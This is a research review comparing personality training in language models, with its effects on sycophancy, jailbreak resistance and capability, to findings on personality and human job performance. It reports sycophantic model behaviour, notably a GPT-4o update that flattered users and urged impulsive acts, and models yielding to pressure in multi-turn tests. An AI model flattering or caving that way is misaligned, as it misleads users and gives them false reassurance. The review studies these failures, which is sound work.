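If warmth does harm because of what usually accompanies it in training conversations, training on conversations without that accompaniment should reduce the harm. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested this idea on safety rather than accuracy. In ordinary data, a warm reply nearly always grants the user's request, so a model may learn warmth and compliance together. They had GPT-4o rewrite ShareGPT conversations so that the user was disagreeable (skeptical, blunt and hard to influence) and the assistant stayed warm while calming things down.

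Models trained on these conversations usually resisted jailbreaks better than models with ordinary warm training did. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. The improvement was clearest in Llama-3.1-8B. All four models also became warmer than the originals, though Llama and Mistral gained only about half as much warmth as they did from ordinary warm training. Training on conversations in which only the user was disagreeable also improved safety, but it made two of the four models colder.

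The safety scores may make the method look safer than it is. The jailbreak test counts any reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. A model that has learned to calm people down will often apologize, and could do so before giving harmful help.

General knowledge fell slightly in all four models, by 1.5 to 3.9 points on MMLU. Cheung and Yang don't report the same figure for ordinary warm training, so we can't tell how much of the loss their method caused. But they do note that warm training makes models worse at keeping to a multiple-choice format. In the earlier study, Ibrahim and colleagues used MMLU prompts with no solved examples to show the model how to format its answer, so some of the 8.6 points that Llama-8b lost there may be due to formatting errors rather than lost knowledge.

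### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering toward agreeableness

Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, compared three ways of raising each Big Five trait in Gemma-2-2B, and two of them in Llama-3-8B. For the prompting condition, they showed the model sample answers for all five traits and asked it to adopt one. They measured the trait with an automatic classifier and tested general knowledge with MMLU. They also used GAIA, a set of practical tasks for AI assistants. The results for agreeableness were:

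| Model and method | Change in trait, 0 to 1 | MMLU, points | GAIA, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, prompting | +0.50 | −7 | +9 |
| Gemma, steering | +0.44 | −45 | −6 |
| Gemma, fine-tuning | +0.97 | −13 | −8 |
| Llama, prompting | +0.32 | −1 | −4 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | +0.95 | −3 | 0 |

In Gemma, steering produced less than half as much agreeableness as fine-tuning but lowered the MMLU score more than three times as much. This is strong evidence that steering itself caused some of the drop, because if agreeableness alone were responsible, the fine-tuned model should have lost more.

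A 45-point drop is also too large to come from lost knowledge alone. Guessing gets 25% on a four-option test, so the unsteered Gemma would have needed at least 70% to drop that far and still match guessing. The much larger Llama-3.1-8B scored only 64% in Cheung and Yang's experiments. The steered Gemma was probably giving unreadable answers or favoring certain answer letters. Steering toward conscientiousness lowered its score by almost as much, 43 points, even though conscientious people don't usually do badly on exams.

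Prompting lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 6 to 8 points for all five traits. Because the losses were so similar, they probably came from the long prompt, which was much the same for each trait. The effect of fine-tuning depended on the trait. In Gemma, extraversion and conscientiousness did not lower the score, while agreeableness lowered it by 13 points and neuroticism by 15. In Llama, no trait lowered the score by more than 3 points, but agreeableness lowered it the most.

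This hints that agreeableness itself reduces capability somewhat, but the evidence is weak because Handa and colleagues had no control trained on neutral answers and didn't fine-tune toward the low end of any trait. They recommend prompting where preserving capability is essential, and fine-tuning where a strong, stable trait is worth some loss. Judging by their figures for Llama, fine-tuning looks better than this recommendation suggests, since it raised agreeableness nearly three times as much as prompting did and lost 2 more points on MMLU.

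### Character training and the tests it passes

Commercial developers go further than rewriting replies, but they publish few details of how they train a model's character. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public version of the process and used it to give three small models 11 personas, including a humorous assistant, a loving one and a candid one devoted to human flourishing.

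The method begins with about ten first-person statements describing a character, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts while playing that character, and the small model answers the same prompts in its usual way. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, then makes the small model more likely to write like the larger one and less likely to write as it did before.

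The model next writes its own training data: 10,000 descriptions of its character, such as an encyclopedia article about itself, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. A final round of fine-tuning on these texts fills in details that the original ten statements left out.

Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss on common capability benchmarks. They also found the new characters more coherent than those they produced by steering, and harder to dislodge with adversarial prompts. To check that the characters had changed, they let each model choose between two traits without naming its choice, then had another model identify which it had picked. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits correlated at 0.44 on average before training and at 0.87 after training toward the same persona. So ineffective training does not explain why capability was preserved.

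This is good evidence that a model can acquire a strong character without a general loss of ability, but much weaker evidence that the model will still tell people the truth. Most of the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained also kept their scores on standard benchmarks, but they gave worse medical answers. One of the 11 personas in *Open Character Training* is sycophantic by design, which shows that such benchmarks can miss sycophancy.

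The same problem appeared in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that went out to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

The update had generally scored well on OpenAI's usual tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality among other things, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive results.

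The company initially said that several changes had combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreeable replies. This weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. This training rewards a model for pleasing people, whereas the warmth experiments only gave it friendly text to imitate. The episode therefore doesn't show whether a warm tone causes sycophancy, but it confirms that a model can become seriously sycophantic while its ordinary test scores stay good.

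### What it costs to suppress sycophancy

Removing sycophancy from a model can also make it less willing to correct a mistake when given good evidence. A model should keep a correct answer if a user only asks "Are you sure?", but change a wrong one if the user provides a reliable source that shows the error. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations in four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

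Before the researchers trained it, Llama-3.1-8B gave up a correct answer under pressure alone 70.5% of the time, averaged over four sets of questions, and corrected a wrong answer 60.7% of the time when shown good evidence. The researchers then used DPO to train it to hold on to correct answers. On a set of fact-checking questions, the trained model gave up correct answers under pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong ones 53.7 points less often.

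In three of the four models, training to resist pressure worked on every set of questions but made the models less responsive to evidence on three of the four sets. Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave in before training, yielded more afterward. Accuracy on questions without pushback changed by −8.5 to +7.8 points, with an average close to zero, so a test of first answers would usually have missed the damage.

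Training on both skills together worked better. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B each improved at both skills on three of the four sets. Much of the tradeoff therefore seems to come from training data in which keeping the original answer is always right. But Ma and colleagues found that many of the same neurons and attention heads drive both kinds of answer change, which may be why even the combined training sometimes failed.

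Newer models can lose warmth in the same way. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that were current in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another language model played a user who kept pressing for agreement over five messages. In one scenario, the user was anxious about a performance review and wanted help justifying the manipulation of test data.

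A judge model scored each conversation for sycophancy and, separately, for failures of support. A model fails at support if it ignores or misrepresents the feelings or worries the user has shared, or overrides a decision that belongs to the user. A model can avoid both sycophancy and failures of support, for example by acknowledging that someone feels humiliated while still telling them that the earth is round.

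With an ordinary system prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately kept the harder scenarios. Of the failures, 94% came after the first reply, so single-question tests, like those in the warmth experiment, may miss much of the sycophancy.

The researchers then tried a prompt that told the models to put accuracy first, and for four of the models a balanced one that also asked for warmth in proportion to what the user had shared. Two of the models show the range of results:

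| Model and prompt | Sycophancy | Failures of support |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, balanced | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models, by 24 to 57 points, but it also increased failures of support in all eight, and the increase was statistically significant in five. The prompt also asked for a neutral tone, which explains some of the coldness but apparently not all of it. Pulipaka and colleagues tried an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth on a smaller set of scenarios, and failures of support still rose in two of the four models tested.

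The balanced prompt cut sycophancy by about half or more in all four models without making them colder. The researchers had tuned it against their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. It also left sycophancy 5 to 18 points higher than the accuracy prompt did. A developer can make a model both kinder and more truthful than the ordinary version, but the most truthful version in these tests was colder.

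## How personality relates to job performance in people

Employers similarly may want friendly, reliable staff, but they also need to know whether such people do the job better. Industrial-organizational psychology, the study of people at work, has a large body of evidence on this. The early evidence was discouraging, and from the mid-1960s until about 1990 most of the field doubted that personality tests were much use in hiring. Opinion shifted once researchers pooled their studies and found that the value of most traits depends on the job.

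### From a questionnaire to a validity coefficient

In a typical study, employees fill in a personality questionnaire and their supervisors rate their work. The researcher converts both sets of scores to standard deviations above or below the average, multiplies each person's two scores together, and averages the products:

r = average of (trait score × performance score)

If people with more of the trait tend to perform better, most of the products are positive and so is r, which can range from −1 to 1. Psychologists call this correlation a validity coefficient because it measures how well the questionnaire predicts performance.

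Supervisors may rate pleasant employees higher just for being pleasant. *The Person–Situation Debate Revisited* (Judge and Zapata, 2015) collected 125 studies of personality and job performance. Personality generally predicted performance less well when the studies used objective measures instead of ratings. It also predicted less well when researchers gave the personality questionnaire first and measured performance later, which is closer to what employers do when hiring.

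Most correlations between personality scores and job performance scores lie between 0 and 0.3. The table shows what two values in that range mean if both scores follow a bell curve.

| | r = 0.10 | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance in performance that goes with the trait | 1% | 6% |
| Chance that, of two random employees, the one with more of the trait performs better | 53% | 58% |
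| Expected performance of the top-scoring tenth | 57th percentile | 67th percentile |

An employer can therefore predict almost nothing about one applicant from a trait with a coefficient of 0.10. A company that hires thousands of people can still benefit from using it, since a small average gain adds up. A trait with a coefficient of 0.25 is useful, though an employer who picked the higher scorer of two people would still pick the worse performer 42% of the time.

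The coefficient comes from comparing different people, so it doesn't show how one person's work would change if they became more agreeable. Agreeable employees may differ from disagreeable ones in upbringing, health or experience, and any of these could affect their work.

### Averaging many studies

A single study is rarely enough to show how a trait relates to job performance. Judge and Zapata's 66 studies of agreeableness averaged 193 people each. If the true correlation with performance were 0.05 everywhere, chance alone would spread the results of studies that size mostly between −0.09 and 0.19. One company could therefore conclude that agreeable people do worse while another concludes that they do noticeably better.

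A meta-analysis combines the studies. The simplest version weights each correlation by the number of people behind it:

average r = sum of (n × r) ÷ sum of n

The next step is to test whether the correlations vary more than would be expected by chance. If they do, the jobs, the people or the methods must differ in some way that affects the correlation. Otherwise, a single figure can be used for all jobs.

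Judge and Zapata report these averages for the Big Five, along with corrected versions:

| Trait | Average r | Corrected r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.18 to 0.23 |
| Emotional stability | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| Agreeableness | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Openness | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.07 |

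The value of agreeableness seems to differ between jobs much more than the value of conscientiousness does, judging by the widths of their intervals. With 17,101 people, chance alone would give conscientiousness an interval of roughly ±0.02, and the reported one is not much wider. Chance would also give agreeableness about ±0.02, but its reported interval is ±0.04.

### Corrections, and the dispute over them

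The corrected figures are larger because researchers adjust for measurement error. Someone who takes the same questionnaire twice will get slightly different scores, and this random variation weakens any correlation. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that isn't random. The usual correction is

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of trait score × reliability of performance score)

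Among the studies that reported reliability, the average was 0.79 for personality measures and 0.85 for performance measures. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.16 for this measurement error gives 0.16 ÷ √(0.79 × 0.85), or about 0.20, close to the 0.21 in the table.

The result depends heavily on what counts as error. If two supervisors rate the same employees and their ratings correlate at only 0.5, a researcher who treats all their disagreement as random error would use 0.5 instead of 0.85, and the same 0.16 would become 0.25. But the supervisors may disagree because they see different parts of an employee's work, in which case this correction is too large.

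Another objection, from management researcher Michael Wilmot's *Personality and its Impacts across the Behavioral Sciences* (2017), is that correcting for error in the personality measure gives higher validities than an organization would see in practice, because employers have to hire on the scores applicants actually get, including random variation. Correcting only for error in the performance measure raises the validity from 0.16 to 0.17.

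The second standard correction deals with restricted range. A company that hires only conscientious applicants ends up with employees who are all fairly conscientious. The differences that remain are small, so they predict little, even if conscientiousness matters a great deal. Let u be the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. Then

corrected r = u × r ÷ √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

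If applicants vary 25% more than employees do, u = 1.25 and an observed 0.20 becomes 0.25.

Paul Sackett and three colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had used this correction far too freely. In most validity studies, the participants are current employees whose employer did not use the test to hire them. Their scores may be only slightly restricted, yet meta-analyses often applied a value of u taken from companies that had hired on the test. Sackett and his colleagues made their largest revision to tests of general mental ability, lowering the estimated validity from the standard 0.51 to 0.31. In 2023, other specialists, including Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, objected that current employees have also been selected in some way, so leaving their results uncorrected can understate validity.

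This dispute matters less for personality, as long as employees vary nearly as much as applicants. If employees' scores vary 90% as much, the correction raises a correlation of 0.20 to only 0.22. The dispute matters even less for the finding that traits predict performance better in some jobs than in others. When Judge and Zapata repeated their analysis of job differences with uncorrected correlations, no coefficient changed by more than 0.012, and most were between 0.2 and 0.4. Anyone quoting a single validity coefficient should still say whether it includes corrections.

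### Which traits predict performance in which jobs

The meta-analysis that did most to revive the field was Barrick and Mount's *The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance* (1991). They compared professionals, police, managers, salespeople, and skilled or semi-skilled workers. They also separated three measures of success, which were performance on the job, performance in training, and personnel records.

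Conscientiousness predicted all three measures in all five groups. Extraversion predicted performance among managers and salespeople, who spend much of their time dealing with others. Extraversion and openness predicted success in training, whatever the occupation. The remaining links held for some occupations and measures but were small, with corrected correlations below 0.10.

Ten years later, the broad findings were settled. In *Personality and Performance at the Beginning of the New Millennium*, Barrick, Mount and Judge (2001) called for a moratorium on meta-analyses of this type so that researchers would study how personality and performance are linked. They also described the validities as "somewhat disappointing", which is fair if the aim is a single validity estimate for each trait.

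Newer and much larger syntheses give similar averages. *Big five personality traits and performance* (2021) combines 54 meta-analyses of job and academic performance, covering 554,778 people. Overall, performance had a correlation of 0.19 with conscientiousness and 0.10 with agreeableness. Some correlations differed considerably between work and school. Extraversion had a correlation of 0.14 with job performance but −0.01 with academic performance, and neuroticism had a correlation of −0.15 with job performance but −0.03 with academic performance.

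The closest look at occupations comes from Wilmot and Deniz Ones, in *Occupational characteristics moderate personality–performance relations in major occupational groups* (2021). They combined 15 meta-analyses covering 89,639 workers in nine groups, including clerical work and customer service. Performance meant either a supervisor's overall rating or an objective result. Conscientiousness predicted performance in every group. In seven groups, another trait also had a higher validity than it had elsewhere:

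| Occupational group | Trait with a higher validity than elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | Agreeableness |
| Sales, management | Extraversion |
| Law enforcement, military, skilled and semi-skilled work | Emotional stability |
| Professional work | Openness |

Occupational experts mostly anticipated these pairings. For seven of the nine groups, the two traits they rated as most relevant were also the two that best predicted performance. When they were wrong, they tended to overrate the trait that outsiders notice. For example, they put agreeableness first for healthcare, but *How Personality and Occupation Interact* (Simpson and Wilmot, 2022) reports that conscientiousness predicted performance more strongly.

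Restricted range could also explain part of that result. Simpson and Wilmot point out that disagreeable people seldom become nurses. If nearly all the nurses on a ward are kind, differences in kindness can't predict much about which of them perform better, even if patients would suffer badly without it. A low correlation between agreeableness and performance within healthcare therefore wouldn't show that hospitals could do without agreeable staff.

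Wilmot and Ones also ranked the groups by complexity, or how intellectually demanding the work is. Personality as a whole predicted performance best at moderate complexity, which they call a possible "goldilocks range", and less well at either end. According to the University of Arkansas' *Personality Traits Predict Performance Differently Across Different Jobs*, conscientiousness had a stronger effect in jobs with low or medium demands than in the most demanding jobs, while extraversion had its strongest effect in the middle. With only nine groups, one or two unusual occupations could produce a peak in the middle. Simpson and Wilmot report that the researchers want others to replicate the result.

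### Why the job matters

Psychologists have two main explanations for these differences. One is situation strength, the degree to which a job dictates what people do. Forging machine operators follow a set procedure, so an outgoing operator and a shy one do much the same thing. A judge or a hairdresser has far more discretion, so personality can show in the work. This explanation applies equally to every trait and predicts higher validity coefficients in jobs with loose rules and low stakes.

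The other explanation, trait activation, is specific to each trait. A job activates a trait when it calls for the behavior that goes with that trait. Flight attendants need patience with angry passengers, and airlines value it, so agreeable flight attendants have an advantage. Molecular biologists seldom meet angry people at work, so on this account agreeableness has less opportunity to help them, though it does them no harm.

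Judge and Zapata tested both explanations at once. Each of their 125 studies covered a single occupation. They looked up the occupation in O*NET, a US government database that rates jobs from 0 to 100 on features such as freedom to make decisions and level of competition. As a check, they had 81 researchers rate a sample of jobs, and those ratings agreed fairly well with the database. Then they used the job features to predict the size of the correlation between each trait and performance. The table gives the statistically significant coefficients for three traits.

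| Feature of the job | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom and variety in how the work is done | +0.42 | +0.30 | +0.35 |
| Serious consequences for others | −0.32 | – | – |
| Working independently | +0.31 | +0.23 | – |
| Attention to detail | +0.41 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
| Social skills | +0.26 | – | +0.24 |
| Competition | −0.40 | – | +0.25 |
| Innovation | – | +0.22 | – |
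| Unpleasant or angry people | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.31 |

The −0.40 is a change in the correlation between agreeableness and performance, not the correlation itself in competitive jobs. It only makes sense in standard deviations, because the job ratings run from 0 to 100. In occupations one standard deviation more competitive than average, the correlation is lower by 0.40 of its own standard deviation across studies. If that standard deviation is 0.15, the correlation falls by 0.06, which would cancel the average benefit of agreeableness. Agreeable people would then do about as well as disagreeable ones in a typical competitive job, and would probably do worse only in the most competitive occupations.

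The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.17 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.73 to −0.07. Its direction does fit the theory, though. Agreeable people want to cooperate and avoid conflict, and coaches, financial managers and advertising sales managers can't always do that. Extraverts enjoy competition, and their advantage is larger in more competitive jobs.

All five traits predicted performance better when people had more freedom in how they did their work, which fits the theory of situation strength. High stakes weakened prediction only for agreeableness and openness. Overall, the features specific to each trait explained more than situation strength did, and for agreeableness they accounted for about three quarters of what the analysis could explain.

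Personality predicts job performance moderately well under the most favorable conditions. Judge and Zapata predict a correlation of 0.31 for agreeableness in the weakest situations, compared with an average of 0.11. That average is higher than the 0.06 given earlier, probably because it gives large studies less weight. At 0.31, the more agreeable of two employees would be the better performer about 60% of the time.

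Conscientious people unexpectedly had less of an advantage in jobs that require attention to detail. Judge and Zapata found the likely reason by splitting the trait. Dutifulness and order predicted performance better in detailed work (+0.29), while the drive for achievement predicted it less well (−0.21). An ambitious clerk, for example, may find careful filing frustrating. The combined figure was negative because more of their studies had measured the drive for achievement. So even when researchers know what a job demands, a measure of a broad trait can mask opposite patterns in its narrower parts.

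Wilmot and Ones found that personality mattered most in moderately complex jobs, which the two explanations don't fully account for. Highly complex jobs usually give people a lot of freedom, so situation strength implies that personality should matter most there. Perhaps performance in those jobs depends more on knowledge and intelligence, or perhaps the people in them differ less in personality.

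### What agreeableness is good for

Agreeableness looks better when researchers also count outcomes other than job performance. *Agreeableness and Its Consequences* (Wilmot and Ones, 2022) combines 142 meta-analyses of 275 variables, based on more than 1.9 million people, according to a University of Arkansas summary. Agreeableness had a desirable relationship with 93% of the variables.

That percentage includes every correlation in the desirable direction, whatever its size, so a correlation of 0.06 with job performance counts as much as a strong one with a happy marriage. It also depends on which variables researchers have chosen to study, and many of them concern well-being and relationships, where one would expect kind people to do well.

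In the University of Arkansas podcast *Can Personality Affect Job Performance?*, Wilmot described findings that agreeable people cooperate well, settle quickly into new groups, and are less likely to cheat, steal or behave aggressively. An employer would value all of this, though little of it may appear in a rating of how well someone does their own tasks.

He lists several drawbacks of being agreeable. Agreeable people tend to be lenient when they evaluate colleagues and leaders, because "they prioritize people over performance". They can be unassertive, avoid arguments and let others take advantage of them. They also tend to earn less and win fewer promotions, partly because they don't ask. Lower pay hurts the employee but is weak evidence about the quality of their work. Leniency can affect the work itself, because a manager who overrates weak work may leave mistakes uncorrected.

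Most of these drawbacks seem to come more from politeness than from compassion. The Big Five score for agreeableness combines the two, so studies that use it can't show which one is responsible.

### Optimism

Much of the research on optimism and performance measures explanatory style, the way a person habitually explains what happens to them. After a failure, a pessimist tends to think "it's my fault, it will always be like this, and it will ruin everything else", while an optimist blames something temporary and limited. Explanatory style is related to expecting good outcomes but isn't the same, since someone can explain a past failure optimistically and still expect to fail again.

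The best-known workplace evidence on optimism comes from a 1986 study of life insurance agents by the psychologists Martin Seligman and Peter Schulman. They reported that agents in the more optimistic half of a sample had sold 37% more insurance in their first two years than those in the pessimistic half. They also followed newly hired agents for a year, and the optimistic half stayed in the job at twice the rate of the others. Agents hear "no" many times a day, and one who takes each refusal as proof of incompetence is likely to stop calling. Trait activation would predict a similar benefit from optimism in a job with so much rejection.

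By contrast, Jason Satterfield, John Monahan and Seligman reported in 1997 that students with a pessimistic explanatory style got better grades than optimists at the University of Virginia's law school. This may be because legal work rewards people who look for what could go wrong, such as a flaw in a contract. But the study covered only one group of students at one school, and grades are not the same as success as a lawyer.

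Both studies compared different people, so neither proves that optimism caused the difference. Agents who were already good at selling, for example, had more reason to feel optimistic. In 2015, Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore tested causation more directly in a series of experiments, some of which examined whether optimism improves performance as much as people believe. Optimism made participants persist longer, but it improved their performance less than others had predicted.

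The gap between persistence and performance helps explain the other two studies. An insurance agent who makes more calls will usually sell more policies, so persistence leads almost directly to results. On a task with right and wrong answers, more time helps only if the person is able to find the answer. But short experiments can't show what optimism does over a career, and a salesperson's persistence brings results over months.

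People also seem to know when optimism is useful. In other experiments in the same series, participants recommended more of it to someone carrying out a decision than to someone still making one. That is sensible advice for a surgeon or an investor, who should weigh the risks soberly before starting and then proceed without dwelling on them.

### When more of a good trait stops helping

A correlation describes a straight-line relationship, in which each extra unit of a trait adds the same amount of performance. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2012) tests whether this holds for conscientiousness and emotional stability in two samples. In both, the relationships were generally curved, with the benefit fading as the trait increased and disappearing beyond a certain point. The performance measures were how well people did their tasks, how much they helped beyond their duties, and how often they behaved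 in ways that harmed the organization.

The benefit ran out earlier in simple jobs than in complex ones. This makes sense for conscientiousness, since a third check may reveal another error in a complicated contract but just takes extra time on a simple form.

The simplest model of such a curve adds a squared term. With x as the trait in standard deviations from the average,

performance = bx − cx²

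The benefit of a small increase in the trait is b − 2cx, which reaches zero at x = b ÷ (2c). Suppose b is 0.2 in two invented jobs, and c is 0.05 in the complex job and 0.10 in the simple one. More of the trait then helps up to two standard deviations above average in the complex job, but only up to one in the simple job. Compared with someone who has an average level of the trait, a person at two standard deviations performs 0.2 better in the complex job and no better in the simple one.

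An ordinary correlation would miss this. People below and above the average contribute equally to the squared term, so it cancels out, and r is about 0.2 in both jobs. This also removes an apparent conflict with Wilmot and Ones, who found that conscientiousness matters less in the most demanding jobs. The correlation measures how much performance rises with the trait around the average, while the turning point is the level at which more of the trait stops helping. In a demanding job, performance could well rise more slowly with conscientiousness but keep rising up to a higher level of it.

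A trait's benefit can level off without the trait becoming harmful. In the model above, performance falls beyond the turning point even if real employees' performance only levels off, because a squared term always bends the curve back down. To show harm, researchers need enough people past that point, and there are few of them. Among 200 employees, only four or five will typically score more than two standard deviations above the average on any trait. Studies of ordinary workers therefore provide little evidence about extreme levels of conscientiousness, agreeableness or optimism, which a developer can easily produce in a language model.

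## Does the job-dependence carry over to models?

In people, the value of a trait varies with the job. To show the same for language models, researchers have to impose a trait on a model in the same way for at least two kinds of task and find that its effects differ. A loss on one test isn't enough, and neither is a similar loss on every test. Three studies from 2026, covering social skills, teamwork between models, and standard reasoning tests, come close to this comparison.

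### Agreeableness on a test of social skills

*SocialEval* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 153 branching stories, written by screenwriters, about situations such as cooperation, competition and conflict. In one part, a model plays the main character and tries to reach a goal. The models preferred kind and cooperative lines even where these led to failure, and the best model reached its goal less often than the average person, by 17 percentage points in English. The other part has 2,493 multiple-choice questions about 32 abilities, in which the model picks the line of dialogue that shows a particular ability.

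Zhang and colleagues gave these ability questions to a model with 8 billion weights while steering it with the autoencoder feature they had found for agreeableness. On a separate personality test, the unsteered model chose the agreeable option 70.5% of the time. Steering raised this to 78.5% in one direction and lowered it to 62.8% in the other. The table shows the percentage of ability questions the model answered correctly.

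| Ability | Steered to be disagreeable | Unsteered | Steered to be agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger management | 29.4 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Ethical competence | 43.7 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Social warmth | 49.4 | 50.0 | 50.6 |
| Creative skill | 66.7 | 63.3 | 46.7 |
| Organizational skill | 63.6 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| Detail management | 53.7 | 50.0 | 36.5 |
| Information processing | 47.2 | 47.2 | 38.9 |
| Decision-making | 49.3 | 47.1 | 41.7 |
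| Goal regulation | 40.7 | 38.9 | 35.2 |
| Leadership | 48.7 | 46.2 | 43.6 |

Zhang and colleagues report that agreeableness improved anger management, ethical competence and social warmth, and mildly reduced performance on self-directed tasks and those that involve carrying out a plan. But the agreeable model did no better than the unsteered one at anger management or ethical competence, and only 0.6 points better at social warmth. The rest of the improvement appears only in comparison with the disagreeable model. A July follow-up, *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026), more accurately describes the gains as relative to negative steering.

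Some of the losses were more than mild, at 17 points for creative skill and 13 for detail management. They don't look like general damage from steering, because the disagreeable model scored slightly higher than the unsteered one on most of the same abilities. Under the earlier split, the directional part of the creative skill loss is 10 points and the shared part is about 7. So something the feature encodes, perhaps agreeableness, seems to make these questions harder for the model.

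The evidence is weak, though. The scores for organizational skill match 7, 6 and 5 correct answers out of 11, so the agreeable model may have answered only one fewer question correctly. The scores for creative skill match 20, 19 and 14 out of 30. If the scores are independent, that 17-point loss is only about 1.3 standard errors, and the loss in detail management is about 1.4. The table also shows only ten of the 32 abilities. The researchers chose them as characteristic of the trait, and choosing the clearest changes makes any pattern look stronger.

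The steering strength is uncertain too. The January paper gives it as ±5 and the July paper as ±1, yet their scores are identical to four decimal places. Steering toward neuroticism also raised the social warmth score by 6 points, ten times as much as steering toward agreeableness did, which is hard to reconcile with what those traits mean in people.

### Teams of disagreeable models

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, tested low agreeableness on three kinds of work. They used the system prompt to tell every model in a team that it was "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and four similar things. They didn't steer or retrain the models, so damage from those methods can't explain the results.

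Teams of three models wrote simple games, teams of five developed research ideas, and pairs haggled over the price of consumer goods. A language model judged how many milestones each game and research team reached. The researchers worried that words such as "unkind" might provoke hostility as well as low agreeableness, so they also tried a neutral description: direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus, and preferring efficiency to diplomacy. The table gives the average number of milestones.

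| Model | Coding: ordinary | Coding: hostile wording | Coding: neutral wording | Research: ordinary | Research: hostile wording | Research: neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |

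The hostile wording changed how the teams talked in both tasks. In one coding run, a Claude agent called its teammate an "incompetent fool". But the Claude teams reached as many coding milestones as before, and the drop in coding milestones was statistically significant only for Grok-3. In the research task, the number of milestones reached fell significantly for every model except Claude.

Keluskar and colleagues explain the difference by what each team has to produce. Code must follow strict syntax and meet its specification, however rudely the team members talk to one another. A research idea comes out of the discussion itself, so a bad discussion leads to a worse idea. This resembles situation strength in human jobs, where personality matters less when the work dictates what people do.

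The explanation is plausible, but the contrast between coding and research comes mostly from GPT-4o. With hostile wording, GPT-4o teams lost 14% of their milestones in coding and 66% in research. Grok-3 teams lost 23% and 30%, DeepSeek teams lost 27% and 40%, and Claude teams lost none in either task.

The coding experiment could also have missed a large loss, because it used only five tasks. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o runs from a gain of 0.35 standard deviations to a loss of 1.46, which includes the loss of 1.41 that GPT-4o teams showed in research. The researchers found no drop in code quality either, but the ordinary teams' code already averaged less than 2 out of 5, so it had little room to get worse.

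With neutral wording, the average change across the four models was similar in the two tasks, at −17% in coding and −14% in research. Much of the apparent difference between the tasks may therefore come from how models respond to hostile adjectives in a prompt. Because of this result, *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) describes each of its personalities in neutral words, with one strength and one caveat.

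Bargaining gives clearer results. The table shows how often the buyer and seller agreed on a price.

| Model | Agreeable | Ordinary | Disagreeable, neutral wording | Disagreeable, hostile wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 37% | 16% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 31% | 10% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26% | 18% | 7% | 0% |

The order is the same for all three models, and even the neutral wording cut agreements by more than half. (Another table in the study lists the ordinary Claude pairs at 40%, which would widen the gap.) The disagreeable models still took part. GPT-4o agents with the hostile wording moved away from their opening offer in 90% of runs, compared with 95% for ordinary ones, but they almost never accepted an offer.

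It is less clear whether the agreeable negotiators did their job better, because the study counted agreements but didn't measure how good the price was for either side. A buyer who accepts any price always reaches a deal, and Keluskar and colleagues cite earlier work in which agreeable models made more concessions. A company wants its negotiator to get good deals, so agreeableness might be a handicap.

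The size of the effect also depends on the kind of negotiation. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agreeable models reached agreement in 20% of runs of a task built around conflict, but in 90% of runs of a cooperative survival exercise. Disagreeable models still reached agreement in 70% of runs of the survival exercise, where everyone wants the same outcome.

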